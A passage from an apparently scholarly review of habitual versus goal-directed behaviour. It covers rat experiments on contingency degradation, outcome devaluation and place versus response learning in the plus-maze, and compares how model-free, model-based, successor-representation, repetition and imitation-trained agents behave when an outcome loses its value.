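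Free pellets arrive whether or not the rat presses, so the rat also has to learn that the chamber itself predicts food. Piquet, Faugère and Parkes, in *A hippocampo-cortical pathway detects changes in the validity of an action*, found that suppressing activity in the ventral hippocampus made rats less sensitive to degradation, while suppressing the dorsal hippocampus did not. They tested the idea that the affected rats could no longer tell how well the action predicted reward compared with the context. Halbout and colleagues offer a related explanation for the cocaine result. Cocaine is known to strengthen learning about cues that predict reward, which could help rats notice that the chamber alone now predicts pellets. If so, the cocaine-treated rats may have passed the degradation test because they learned faster, without being more goal-directed than the others to begin with.

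The same mismatch appeared with THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, Halbout, Hutson and colleagues (2023) gave rats 14 daily doses and trained them about two months later with grain pellets and sweetened condensed milk. Rats dosed as adults became more sensitive to degradation, while those dosed as adolescents did not, and THC did not affect either group's response to devaluation. The 2016 paper describes an earlier experiment in which depleting dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum, a neighbour of the region linked to habits, disrupted sensitivity to degradation but not to devaluation.

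An animal may learn the new contingency but fail to act on it. Experimenters can test whether people have learned it by asking them how much their actions affect the outcome. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports that the responses of people with the disorder did not match this knowledge. A rat cannot answer such a question, so its failure to adjust could reflect either poor learning or poor use of what it has learned.

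The review *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* suggests restricting conclusions to the manipulation the experimenter performed. Following this advice, one would conclude only that the rats without cocaine were sensitive to devaluation and showed no detectable sensitivity to ten days of degradation. Calling them habitual would contradict the devaluation result.

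### Devaluation after the contingency has gone

If a person responds less once an action stops making a difference, the responses that remain might be habits. Perez, Merlo and colleagues tested this in *The status of human goal-directed actions after manipulations of the action-outcome contingency*. Participants first learned different actions for two outcomes. In one experiment, the target actions then stopped producing the outcomes. In the other, the outcomes arrived regardless of what participants did. The experimenters next made one outcome less desirable and measured responding without delivering any outcomes.

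In the published version, Pérez, Oh and Dickinson report that both treatments significantly reduced responding, but people still responded less for the devalued outcome. In an earlier account of the work, Perez, Merlo and colleagues reported that neither treatment significantly weakened the devaluation effect. Robert Rescorla found the same in rats in 1993 after rewards stopped. The new experiments extended the finding to people and to outcomes that arrive whether or not the person responds.

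The responses that persisted were therefore not just habits. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Dickinson's theory, in which free outcomes should destroy the correlation between responding and reward and so leave responding under habitual control. Perhaps participants kept their original knowledge of what each action produced and learned separately that the actions no longer worked. They may also have treated the final test, which had no free outcomes, as a return to the original arrangement. Because the difference was not significant, there may also have been some weakening that the experiments were too small to detect.

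### A simulated network that keeps pressing

Moskovitz and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of long training in an artificial agent. Their agent contains two neural networks that receive the same inputs. The control network chooses the actions and learns from reward. The default network learns to imitate the control network, under a penalty that pushes it to stay simple. Training maximises

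expected reward − α × (difference between the networks) − β × (complexity of the default network)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the control network's action probabilities are from the default network's. In this simulation, α was 0.1 and β was 1. The control network is therefore penalized whenever its action probabilities differ from the default network's.

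The agent repeatedly chose between "lever press", which earned 1 point half the time, and "leisure", which always earned 0.1. Training lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials. Pressing then earned nothing for 750 trials. The longer the agent had trained, the more often it still pressed at the end of those 750 trials. Removing the default network reduced this persistence.

The size of the penalty helps explain why. Suppose the default network has come to press on 95 per cent of trials. If the control network cut its pressing from 95 to 5 per cent, it would gain 0.09 points per trial from the extra leisure, but the penalty for disagreeing with the default network would be about 0.27. Such a sharp switch would not be worthwhile until the default network had begun to change. After brief training, the default network has a weaker preference for pressing, so the penalty for switching is smaller.

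Moskovitz and colleagues call this change contingency degradation, but it differs from the one Hammond's rats faced. ΔP fell to zero because pressing no longer earned anything, while leisure earned no more than before, which makes the procedure closer to extinction. They also describe an omission version, in which leisure earned an extra point half the time and pressing still earned nothing. A faithful version of degradation would have kept rewarding presses while adding the same chance of a point for leisure.

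The simulation shows that persistence after long training can emerge without a separately programmed habit system that learns from reward. It is weaker evidence that pressure towards simplicity causes the persistence, because the comparison removed the whole default network, not just the penalty on its complexity. Miller and colleagues, whose task the simulation used, had already reproduced insensitivity to degradation by strengthening whichever actions the agent repeated. Because both of the agent's networks kept learning throughout the 750 trials, the result concerns how quickly an agent abandons an old action, and it does not apply to an agent whose weights are frozen.

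## Place and response learning in the cross-shaped maze

Unlike contingency degradation, changing where an animal starts does not require it to learn anything new. A single trial from an unfamiliar starting point can show whether the animal repeats a movement or heads for a place. Psychologists have studied this difference since the 1940s in a plus-shaped maze.

The rat starts at the end of one arm, runs to the middle and turns left or right into a side arm. A rat that reliably finds the food may have learned to turn right, or it may have learned that the food is under the window. According to Goodman, Tolman and his colleagues also considered whether rats might recognise the correct path by details such as knotholes, but ruled this out because earlier experiments suggested that rats had difficulty using them.

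### Three tasks and a probe trial

Experimenters arrange the start and the food in three ways. In the place task, the food stays put while the start changes, so a rat can't always reach the food by making the same turn. In the response task, the food moves with the start, so the same turn always leads to the food even though its location changes. In the dual-solution task, the start and the food both stay put, so a rat can succeed either by going to the same place or by making the same turn.

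| Task | Start | Food | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | North | West | Right |
| Place | South | West | Left |
| Response | North | West | Right |
| Response | South | East | Right |
| Dual-solution | North | West | Right |

After dual-solution training, the experimenter runs a probe trial from the opposite arm. Suppose a rat has always started in the north and found food in the west. To reach the food, it runs south to the middle and turns right. On the probe trial it starts in the south and runs north, so a right turn now takes it east, away from where the food used to be. Psychologists call a rat that makes this turn a response learner. A place learner turns left and goes west.

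This probe can't separate place control from object control, and neither can moving the cup robot's dock. One version of the water maze, in which rats swim to a platform, does separate them. During training, the platform has a visible marker and stays in one spot. The experimenter then moves the marker. Some rats swim to the old spot and others follow the marker. Goodman calls the rats that follow the marker response learners, because the sight of it may simply trigger an approach. The equivalent behaviour in the cup robot would be object control.

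A rat that chose at random would look like a place learner on half of all probe trials. One trial is therefore weak evidence about one rat, and experimenters usually compare groups.

### The controversy over place and response

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) compared how fast rats learned the place task and the response task, assuming that the task learned faster reflected the more natural kind of learning. The rats learned the place task much faster, so Tolman and his colleagues concluded that learning to head for a goal was simpler and more primitive than learning to turn right.

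Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and his colleague McCutchan replied with the dual-solution task. They trained rats in plain surroundings with one landmark, a ten-inch reflective disc just outside the maze. For the probe, they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. Most rats made the same turn as before, and Blodgett and McCutchan concluded that the response disposition was stronger.

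In their experiment, however, a rat that followed the disc might have learned only to run towards it, which Hull could explain as a link between a stimulus and a response. Later experimenters therefore surrounded the maze with several landmarks and moved the rat's starting point instead of the landmarks.

Other laboratories got mixed results over about a decade. Frank Restle reviewed them in 1957 and concluded that rats used whatever relevant cues they had and were not by nature either place learners or response learners. He thought further experiments to settle the matter would be fruitless. When there were many visual cues around the maze, rats learned the place task faster and preferred the place strategy. In bare surroundings, they usually preferred the response strategy. Extra landmarks can slow learning in the response task, perhaps because the rats keep returning to where they last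 found food.

In the dual-solution task, most rats go to the food's place after a little training but repeat the turn after a lot. Tolman anticipated something like this in 1948, when he suggested that repeating one path too many times leaves an animal with a narrow "strip-map" that is little use from a new starting point. More recent work has found that stress, such as that caused by the smell of a predator, also favours the response strategy. Giving rats a memory problem to solve during training can prevent the shift to repeating a turn.

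Long training does not always have this effect. In *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, Asem and Holland found that rats that had to swim used the response strategy first and the place strategy later. Kealy, Diviney and colleagues (2008) found no shift to self-centred navigation in overtrained animals. An experimenter therefore has to run the probe to identify the strategy, rather than infer it from the number of training trials.

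### What remains after the turn takes over

A rat that starts repeating the turn may have forgotten where the food was, or it may still know but no longer act on that knowledge. Packard and McGaugh (1996) found a way to distinguish these possibilities in *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine*. Their rats had four training trials a day for 14 days, always from the same start box to the same baited arm. The experimenters ran one probe trial from the opposite side on day 8, after 28 training trials, and another on day 16, after 56.

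Three minutes before each probe, the rats received injections of either salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences brain cells. Some were injected in the dorsal hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, and others in the dorsolateral caudate nucleus. The latter belongs to the same part of the striatum that later researchers quietened in overtrained mice to restore their sensitivity to devaluation.

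| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Place | Response |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Response |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

By day 16, rats given salt water had switched to repeating the turn. But when lidocaine silenced the caudate nucleus, rats with the same training again went to the food's place rather than choosing at random, as they might have if practice had erased their knowledge of where the food was. On day 8, silencing the hippocampus left rats with no preference, which suggests that the learned turn was not yet strong enough to control their choice.

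The probe therefore shows which strategy controls a rat's choice, but the rat may also have learned another strategy that it isn't using. Goodman describes a similar result in rats that had learned two turns rather than a turn and a place. Disrupting the infralimbic cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, stopped the rats from making a well-practised turn. After they learned a new turn, disrupting the region a second time suppressed the new turn and brought the old one back.

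### Whether going to a place is pursuing a goal

The probe trial can't show whether a rat is acting out of habit or pursuing a goal, because the rat still wants the food as much as before. It might go west because it wants the food there, or might do so even if it didn't want the food. Psychologists have nonetheless traditionally treated response learners as habitual and place learners as goal-directed.

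Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, combined the probe with outcome devaluation. They trained 32 hungry rats on the dual-solution task with chocolate pellets, and 24 completed the experiment. Before one probe, each rat had an hour to eat as many chocolate pellets as it liked. Before the other, on a separate day, it could fill up on its ordinary food, so that it was less hungry but still had reason to want chocolate. The maze contained no food during the probes.

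| Food eaten before the probe | Went to the food's place | Repeated the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food | 14 | 10 |
| Chocolate pellets | 6 | 18 |

The split after ordinary food was no different from chance, but the change after chocolate was statistically significant. Kosaki and colleagues concluded that the place strategy, unlike the response strategy, depends on the food's value. When the rats no longer wanted chocolate, the place strategy lost its influence and habit determined which way they turned.

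Another explanation is that the rats remembered where the chocolate was and avoided it, which left only the arm that the habitual turn led to. Kosaki and colleagues thought this unlikely because rats with no reason to run should have hesitated, but these rats took about as long as before (an average of 11.7 seconds, compared with 9.8 before).

A second experiment makes avoidance an even less likely explanation. The experimenters lit the room unevenly and added more conspicuous landmarks to encourage the place strategy. Ten rats with intact brains mostly went to the food's place, even after filling up on chocolate, but they ran there more slowly. If unwanted chocolate drove rats away, these rats should have switched arms too. Recording only where they went would have missed the effect of devaluation.

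The same experiment included 12 rats with damage to the hippocampus. Most of them repeated the turn, and devaluation changed neither their choices nor their speed. In earlier lever-pressing experiments, rats with such damage were still sensitive to an outcome's value, so a general failure to register that value probably does not explain the result. However, the groups were small, and the evidence that devaluation slowed the intact rats more than the damaged ones was borderline (p = 0.053).

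Devaluation also affected rats' speed in an earlier experiment by Sage and Knowlton, which Kosaki and colleagues discuss. Rats in an eight-arm maze had to either approach lit arms or remember which arms they had already emptied. Making the food unpleasant did not reduce their accuracy at either task. It slowed the rats in the memory task, and it slowed those in the light task early in training but not after extended training.

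### A turn can also be goal-directed

A rat could repeat a turn because it wants food and expects the turn to lead to it. De Leonibus, Luvisetto and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task*, found evidence for this in mice. They trained one group for 26 days and another for 61. On the first probe, most mice in both groups repeated the turn. They then paired the food with illness for some of these response learners and ran another probe from the opposite arm. This devaluation made mice less likely to repeat the turn only in the group trained for 26 days.

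Deactivating the dorsomedial striatum made the less-trained mice insensitive to devaluation, while deactivating the dorsolateral striatum made the overtrained mice sensitive to it.

Kosaki and colleagues suggest that a directly weakened habit could instead explain the result from the less-trained mice. The mice continued normal maze training while the experimenters devalued the food, so they repeatedly encountered the unpleasant food in the goal arm. An extinction test is meant to prevent this direct weakening. Devaluation also made no difference when the less-trained mice started from their usual arm. Even so, the dorsomedial result fits the idea that the less-trained mice's turn was goal-directed, since other experiments have linked that region to goal-directed lever pressing.

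Khamassi and Humphries (2012) argue in *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures* that researchers had conflated the distinction between place and response strategies, which concerns the kind of information an animal uses, with the distinction between model-based and model-free strategies, which concerns how the animal uses it. The two distinctions are independent, so each kind of information can support either goal-directed or habitual control.

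| Behaviour on the probe | Adjusts to the food's value | Does not adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the turn | Mice with 26 days of training, though the result is disputed | Mice with 61 days of training; rats with hippocampal damage |
| Goes to the food's place | Intact rats that ran more slowly after eating chocolate | A location-bound habit |

### Location-bound habits

A habit of always going to the same place looks flexible when the starting point changes, because the robot may take a different route to get there. For example, the cup robot still goes to the end of the shelf when the cup is gone.

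Such a habit needs no plan. Khamassi and Humphries describe a model-free strategy in which each recognised place triggers a stored movement. A rat in the place task could store "from the north arm, turn right" and "from the south arm, turn left". These entries would always take it to the west arm, but neither contains anything about food. If the food moved, the rat would have to learn new movements for both starting points.

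There is less evidence for such rigidity in animals than for habitual turning. Khamassi and Humphries cite experiments in which animals with extensive place training kept going to the previous goal after the experimenters moved it. This behavior is consistent with a habit tied to a location, but an animal that was slow to learn about the change and still expected food there would do the same.

*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) discusses a water-maze experiment in which a hidden platform lay at a fixed distance and direction from a landmark. The experimenters moved both every four trials. On the first trial after each move, intact rats lingered around the old platform location, while rats with hippocampal damage found the new one sooner. But the intact rats learned the new location over the next few trials,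 so they had probably lingered at the old one because they still expected the platform to be there.

A better test for such an expectation is to show an animal that a place is empty without letting it make the trip. Goodman and Packard (2015), in *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition Determines the Effectiveness of Different Extinction Protocols*, trained 21 rats on the place task and 25 on the response task, with about 100 trials each. They then confined some of the rats beside the empty food cup for a minute at a time, ten times a day for three days. When allowed to run again, the confined place-trained rats returned to that arm less often and more slowly than rats that had stayed out of the maze. Confinement did not have this effect on the response-trained rats, even with twice as many confinements. Running to an empty cup reduced the behaviour in both tasks.

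The place-trained rats could not practise a different movement during confinement, so they must have learned something about the place and used it when they next chose where to go. They did not have a location-bound habit, even though they would have gone to the food's place on an ordinary probe trial. To demonstrate such a habit, an experimenter would need to show that an animal still goes to that place from a new start, as readily as a control animal, after it has had the chance to learn that the outcome is gone or worthless.

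Geerts and colleagues built a model in which the place strategy does adjust to value. One part of it stores M(s, s′), the number of visits it expects to make to place s′ after starting from place s, with later visits counting for less. It separately stores R(s′), the reward it expects at each place. The value of being at s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′), summed over all places s′.

The model has a model-based part and a model-free part. If the food in the west arm becomes worthless, the model-based part only has to change the reward for that arm, R(west), to lower the value of every place that leads there. The model-free part learns the value of movements directly from the landmarks in view. The model gives more weight to whichever part has recently made more reliable predictions.

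Geerts and colleagues' model reproduced both the shift that Packard and McGaugh found and the devaluation results of Kosaki and colleagues, which shows that the two sets of findings are compatible. The model explains less well why practice produces the shift, because it has a built-in bias towards the part that needs less computation.

### Navigation strategies in simulated agents

That model's designers supplied one part with places and the other with views of landmarks, so neither part had to learn how to represent space. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, instead trained a neural network on images and examined what it learned. Egocentric means relative to the agent, as in "turn left", and allocentric means relative to the world, as in "go north".

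The agent learned two tasks by reinforcement learning in a simulated square room. In the guidance task, it had to reach a fixed, unmarked spot, using the coloured walls as landmarks. In the aiming task, it had to reach a red cylinder that moved to a new position every ten trials. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every step, which favoured short routes.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agent had two sets of movements. Egocentric movements let it go forward or turn 60 degrees to either side, and allocentric movements let it move or face in any of six fixed compass directions. When the agent had both sets, it came to prefer allocentric movements in the guidance task and egocentric ones in the aiming task. It could still learn either task with only one set.

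Some of the 50 units in the layer just before the network's output resembled place cells, which are active when an animal is in a particular location, whichever way it faces. Others responded to a particular distance and direction from the agent.

| Task | Allocentric movements only | Egocentric movements only |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance (fixed spot) | Units resembling place cells | No units resembling place cells |
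| Aiming (moving cylinder) | Few units resembling place cells, and far fewer units coding distance and direction than with egocentric movements | Mostly units coding distance and direction from the agent |

So neither the task nor the available movements alone determined how the network coded space. An agent could learn to reach a fixed place without any units that resembled place cells. The simulations are weaker evidence about how an animal chooses a strategy, because Vijayabaskaran and Cheng defined the strategy as the set of movements the agent used. An allocentric agent also had compass directions built in, whereas a rat would have to work them out.

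Training performance was a poor indicator of an agent's strategy. In the guidance task, agents with egocentric movements and agents with allocentric movements learned at similar speeds, even in larger rooms. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng then tested them from the 20 per cent of starting positions left out of training. The egocentric agents reached the goal less often, and the gap grew with room size. In the aiming task, the allocentric agents did worse when the cylinder appeared in new positions, especially without the walls and lights that had served as landmarks.

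These tests varied the starting position and the goal's position but not the goal's value. In the guidance task, the agent's images would look the same whether or not the unmarked spot still carried a reward. If an experimenter froze the network's weights and then removed the reward, the agent could not detect the change and would keep going to the same spot, including from many starting positions it had never tried. This behavior would be a habit tied to a location, even if the agent's units resembled place cells.

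Egocentric coding can also allow flexible responses. In *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation*, Shani and Dayan (2026) built an agent that predicted both which places it would visit and which views it would see. It learned values from each set of predictions and added these values together to choose its movements. The agent navigated a grid whose barriers and reward location changed every 1,000 attempts, and the combination helped it adapt quickly to each new layout. A barrier looks much the same from in front wherever it stands, so what the agent had learned about getting round one could carry over to the next.

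## Learning algorithms and simulated agents under devaluation

Experimenters have to infer what a rat has learned from how often it presses a lever, but they can read a simulated agent's stored numbers and work out in advance which learning algorithms would pass a devaluation test. A choice between two pieces of fruit is enough to show how the algorithms differ.

### An apple, a pear and four learners

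An agent stands at a junction in a maze. Going left leads through a red room to an apple worth 10, and going right leads through a blue room to a pear worth 5. After many trips both ways, the agent's stored values have settled and it goes left. The experimenter then takes it out of the maze and gives it a rotten apple. Apples are now worth 0, and the agent has had a chance to learn this without repeating the trip, so it should go right when it returns to the junction.

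A model-free learner keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the standard rule for updating it, known as Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next situation, r is the reward on arriving there, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate η sets how far the value moves with each update. The trips are so short that the discount factor γ can be 1. After training, Q is 10 for going left and 5 for going right. The rule changes an action's value only when the agent takes that action. Because the agent received the rotten apple without going anywhere, the value of left is still 10, and the agent goes left.

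A model-based learner stores T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′, and separately stores R(s′), the reward there. When it has to choose, it calculates

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)], summed over all s′.

The rotten apple changes R(apple) from 10 to 0. Working forward from the junction, the agent finds that left leads through the red room to something worth 0 and right leads through the blue room to something worth 5, so it goes right.

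Dayan proposed the successor representation in 1993. A learner that uses it stores where each action eventually leads but not the steps in between. In this example, M(a, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after the agent takes action a at the junction.

| Action at the junction | Red room | Blue room | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

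As in Geerts and colleagues' maze model, the value of an action is the sum of M(a, s′) × R(s′) over states s′. During training, this gives 10 for left and 5 for right. When R(apple) falls to 0, the value of left falls to 0 and right stays at 5, so the agent goes right. The model-based learner makes the same choice, but this agent does so without simulating the route step by step.

The last learner only strengthens whatever it repeats. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* models habits in this way, with an equation taken from Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's *Habits without Values*. A simple version for two actions is

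H(a) ← H(a) + α × [c(a) − H(a)],

where H(a) is the strength of the habit, α is a learning rate, and c(a) is 1 for the action just performed and 0 for the other. The rule cannot explain why the agent first went left, so suppose that someone who likes apples led it that way 20 times. If α is 0.1, the strength of left rises from 0 to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, while the strength of right stays at 0. The formula contains no term for fruit, so the rotten apple changes nothing and the agent goes left.

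The model-free learner and the repetition learner both fail the test, but they behave differently if they keep learning. Suppose η is 0.5 and the model-free agent keeps going left to worthless apples. Its first trip lowers only the value of walking through the red room's far door, from 10 to 5. The value of going left starts to fall on the second trip and reaches 5, the same as the value of going right, after the third. Ten more trips raise the repetition learner's strength for going left from 0.88 to 0.96, however bad the apples are.

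### Swapping the fruit

Now suppose apples are good again, but the experimenter swaps the fruit, so that the red room leads to the pear and the blue room to the apple. The experimenter puts the agent in each room several times and lets it walk through the far door, but does not let it choose at the junction. The agent should now go right.

The model-based learner updates T for the two rooms. At the junction, it then calculates 5 for left and 10 for right, so it goes right.

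The successor-representation learner also updates its predictions for the two rooms. If it finds itself in the red room, it correctly expects a pear. But its prediction for going left changes only when it goes left, according to the rule

M(a, x) ← M(a, x) + η × [1(s′ = x) + γ × M(s′, x) − M(a, x)],

where x is any place, s′ is the room the agent enters, M(s′, x) is its prediction from that room, and 1(s′ = x) is 1 if the room is x and 0 otherwise. The agent has not made that choice since the swap, so M(left, apple) is still 1. Multiplying by the apple's value gives 10 for left, compared with 5 for right. The agent goes left and ends up with the pear.

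| Learner | After the apple becomes worthless | After the fruit swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Left, to the worthless apple | Left, to the pear |
| Model-based | Right, to the pear | Right, to the apple |
| Successor representation | Right, to the pear | Left, to the pear |
| Repetition only | Left, to the worthless apple | Left, to the pear |

The example needs the two rooms because, if left and right led straight to the fruit, the agent could discover the swap only by making the choice, which would correct the prediction directly. A successor-representation learner could likewise adjust, given enough time, to the contingency degradation that rats undergo, because the rats experience the new relation while they press.

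Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, showed the same weakness in a simulated maze. Their agent first explored the maze at random. After it was placed at one location and learned that there was a reward there, it could immediately take the shortest path from the start. In another task, the agent learned a path to a reward, and the experimenters then blocked the path. They placed the agent beside the barrier until it learned that it could not get through. Back at the start, it headed for the barrier instead of taking the detour. No choice of learning rates or other settings allowed it to pass this test.

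Russek and colleagues also describe two remedies. The agent can recalculate M from its knowledge of single steps each time it chooses, or it can replay remembered steps between trials, so that a change in one place updates its estimates for the places that lead there. With enough replay, even a model-free learner can update its values after an outcome is devalued. An agent's success on a devaluation test therefore does not show whether it planned when it chose.

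People seem to combine these methods. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Momennejad and others in 2017, that had the same structure as the fruit example. Participants learned that one starting point led through an intermediate stage to $10 and another to $1. They then relearned only the second half of each sequence, with the two amounts swapped for some participants and the intermediate stages leading to different endings for others. When participants chose between the original starting points, they adjusted to both changes, but did significantly better when only the amounts had changed. A purely model-free learner would have failed to adjust to either change, and a purely successor-based learner would have failed to adjust when the intermediate stages led to different endings.

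People may have adapted better to changed reward amounts than to changed routes because they learn about rewards faster. The experimenters tested this by changing a reward in a place that participants had learned to avoid. A successor-representation learner would still have trouble with this change, because its predictions depend on its past choices and barely include places it rarely visits. People did about as badly as they did after a change of route, which suggests that stored predictions caused the difficulty.

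A successor-representation learner that avoids the worthless apple is goal-directed by the criteria from animal psychology, because its choice depends on the outcome it predicts and on what that outcome is worth. But the prediction can be out of date. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes Momennejad and colleagues, who describe this inflexibility as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

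### Imitation and habits without values

Model-free learning matches habit only approximately. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that it depends entirely on how rewarding past outcomes were, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome. The repetition learner avoids this objection because its rule contains no term for reward. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues similarly argue in a book chapter that habits may not require reinforcement learning if they form through repetition whether or not a reward follows. Two modelling studies of human choices support a role for repetition. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* found evidence that people learned habitual sequences of actions through repetition alone. This fits Thorndike's law of exercise, which holds that performing an action makes it more likely in future.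 *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a tendency to repeat actions that does not depend directly on past rewards.

Imitation learning resembles this kind of habit formation. Suppose that a person demonstrates the fruit task 20 times, going left 18 times and right twice. A policy that goes left with probability p fits these demonstrations best when p maximises

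18 × log p + 2 × log(1 − p).

The answer is p = 18/20, or 0.9. The repetition rule gives nearly the same value, because the strength of an action performed on 90 per cent of trials settles around 0.9 when α is small. Neither calculation includes the value of the apple, although that value influenced the demonstrator's choices, which the policy copied.

An imitation-trained policy only partly resembles the repetition learner. The repetition learner strengthens its own actions, including its mistakes, while the policy copies a demonstrator's actions and then usually stops learning. The policy can also make its action depend on anything in the camera image. If the demonstrator went left when the apple looked fresh and right when it looked brown, the policy could learn to do the same. It would then avoid brown apples and appear to pass a devaluation test.

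That pass would be hard to interpret, because the policy might have learned only to link a fresh apple with going left and a brown apple with going right. A rat in a devaluation experiment, by contrast, has never practised pressing less for food that makes it sick. A comparable test of an imitation-trained policy would need to make the outcome worthless in a way the demonstrations did not include.

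### Frozen policies that cannot pass

In the fruit example, the model-based learner succeeded because the rotten apple changed one of its stored numbers, R(apple). If the experimenter had frozen all the numbers beforehand, R(apple) would have stayed at 10. The agent would still have worked out correctly that left led to an apple and gone left, so it would have failed the test even though it planned its route.

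The same applies to any frozen policy. Its weights θ and input x determine the probability of each action, π(a | x, θ), where x is everything the policy receives when it acts, including the camera images, the instruction and any memory of earlier events. If an outcome is devalued but x does not change, the action probabilities do not change either, so the policy necessarily fails the devaluation test.

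Changing the reward in the training program and then testing the frozen policy cannot show whether the policy is habitual, because the policy receives no information about the change and is certain to behave as before. The same problem arises when testing a rat that has had no chance to learn that the food is bad. A test of a frozen policy is informative only if one of the policy's inputs, such as the camera image or the instruction, can carry information about the outcome's current value.

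A simulation by Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, shows how much can depend on such an input. They built a network modelled on parts of the rat brain and trained 40 simulated rats to press two levers for different foods. Two inputs indicated whether the rat was full of each food. These inputs acted through a module representing the basolateral amygdala and insular cortex, which earlier experiments had linked to the value of food. Neither lever delivered food during the test.

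| Condition | Presses for the first food | Presses for the second food |
|---|---|---|
| Neither food sated | 7.96 | 10.43 |
| Second food sated | 25.11 | 0.25 |
| Second food sated, module silenced after training | 9.25 | 9.56 |

With the module working, the simulated rats almost stopped pressing the lever for the food they were full of. When the researchers silenced the module after training, the rats pressed both levers about equally, so one food's loss of value no longer affected their choice. The model is evidence about what such a network can do rather than about real rats, because its designers chose the connections to reproduce earlier experiments on brain damage.

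A policy needs an input that carries the goal, but it may make little use of that input. *EVOKE* (2026) tested game-playing agents on 812 pairs of decisions from 134 games they had not seen in training. The two decisions in a pair had the same game state, history and available actions, but different goals that called for different actions. An agent solved a pair only if it ranked a suitable action first under both goals. Random choice would solve 0.3 per cent of pairs.

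The baseline policy solved 19.5 per cent of the pairs. More than half of its errors were choices that would have been correct for the other goal, so it often followed the situation instead of the goal. Training on data with altered goals more than doubled the share of pairs solved. With the full training method, which also taught the agent to rank better actions above worse ones, these habitual errors fell to 6.4 per cent of decisions.

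These decisions tested whether the agent responded to a different goal, not whether it responded to an outcome losing value. Still, the baseline result shows why an experimenter cannot assume that a policy uses its goal input just because it has one. It also suggests a remedy for imitation learning, which is to include the same situation with different goals in the training data, so that the situation alone no longer predicts the correct action.

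### Simulated agents with a built-in habit system

Some simulated agents have both a habitual and a goal-directed controller, and a rule for choosing between them. Their designers want to explain why rats usually stop responding to devaluation after long training.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed that an agent should plan only when planning is worth the time. Their habitual system stores a range of likely values for each action. If the ranges for two actions overlap a lot, knowing the exact values could change the agent's choice, so planning has a large expected benefit. The agent compares this benefit with the reward it would forgo while planning, calculated as the average reward per unit of time multiplied by the planning time. It plans if the benefit is larger, and otherwise uses its stored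 estimates.

The simulated agent could earn food by pressing a lever and then checking the food tray. The researchers made the food unpleasant after either 40 or 240 training trials and then tested the agent without food, averaging the results over 3,000 runs. After 40 trials, the agent was still planning, and devaluation immediately reduced its probability of pressing to 50 per cent, the same as for checking the tray first. The agent trained for 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, and devaluation did not sharply change its pressing. As the test continued, its average reward fell, so it gave up less reward by planning, and it eventually adjusted its behaviour.

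When two levers produced different foods of equal value, the agent kept planning even after 240 trials. The ranges of values for the two levers still overlapped, so an exact calculation was worthwhile. This is another possible explanation for why rats trained with two foods tend to stay goal-directed. The model predicts that they will become habitual if one food is clearly better than the other.

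Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, extended a similar idea from a few discrete choices to a simulated robot that had to see and move. The robot started at the bottom of a T-shaped maze with an exit at each end of the top. It had a 360-degree colour camera of only 16 by 64 pixels and could move in any direction up to a speed limit. Reaching an exit earned a reward, and hitting a wall incurred a 1-point penalty. Each attempt ended when the robot reached an exit or after 60 steps.

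The robot's network represents what it is about to do as four numbers, which Han and colleagues call an intention. The habitual intention depends only on what the robot has seen, while the goal-directed intention also depends on an image of the place it is supposed to reach. To find the goal-directed intention, the program searches for one that is predicted to make the camera view resemble the goal image, with a penalty for departing too far from the habitual intention. The search runs for up to 16 rounds, each of which tries 256 candidates and keeps the best 32. It stops early if the intention that combines the two is already precise enough.

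Each version of the intention has a mean and a standard deviation σ, which measures its uncertainty. The program combines the two by

z = (z_habit / σ_habit² + z_goal / σ_goal²) / (1 / σ_habit² + 1 / σ_goal²),

so the more certain version has more influence. If σ were 0.1 for the habit and 0.2 for the goal, for example, their weights would be 100 and 25, and the habit would contribute 80 per cent of the combined intention. A single policy network turns this intention into movement, whichever version dominates. Reinforcement learning trains the policy network, while the rest of the system also learns to predict camera images and keep the two intentions similar.

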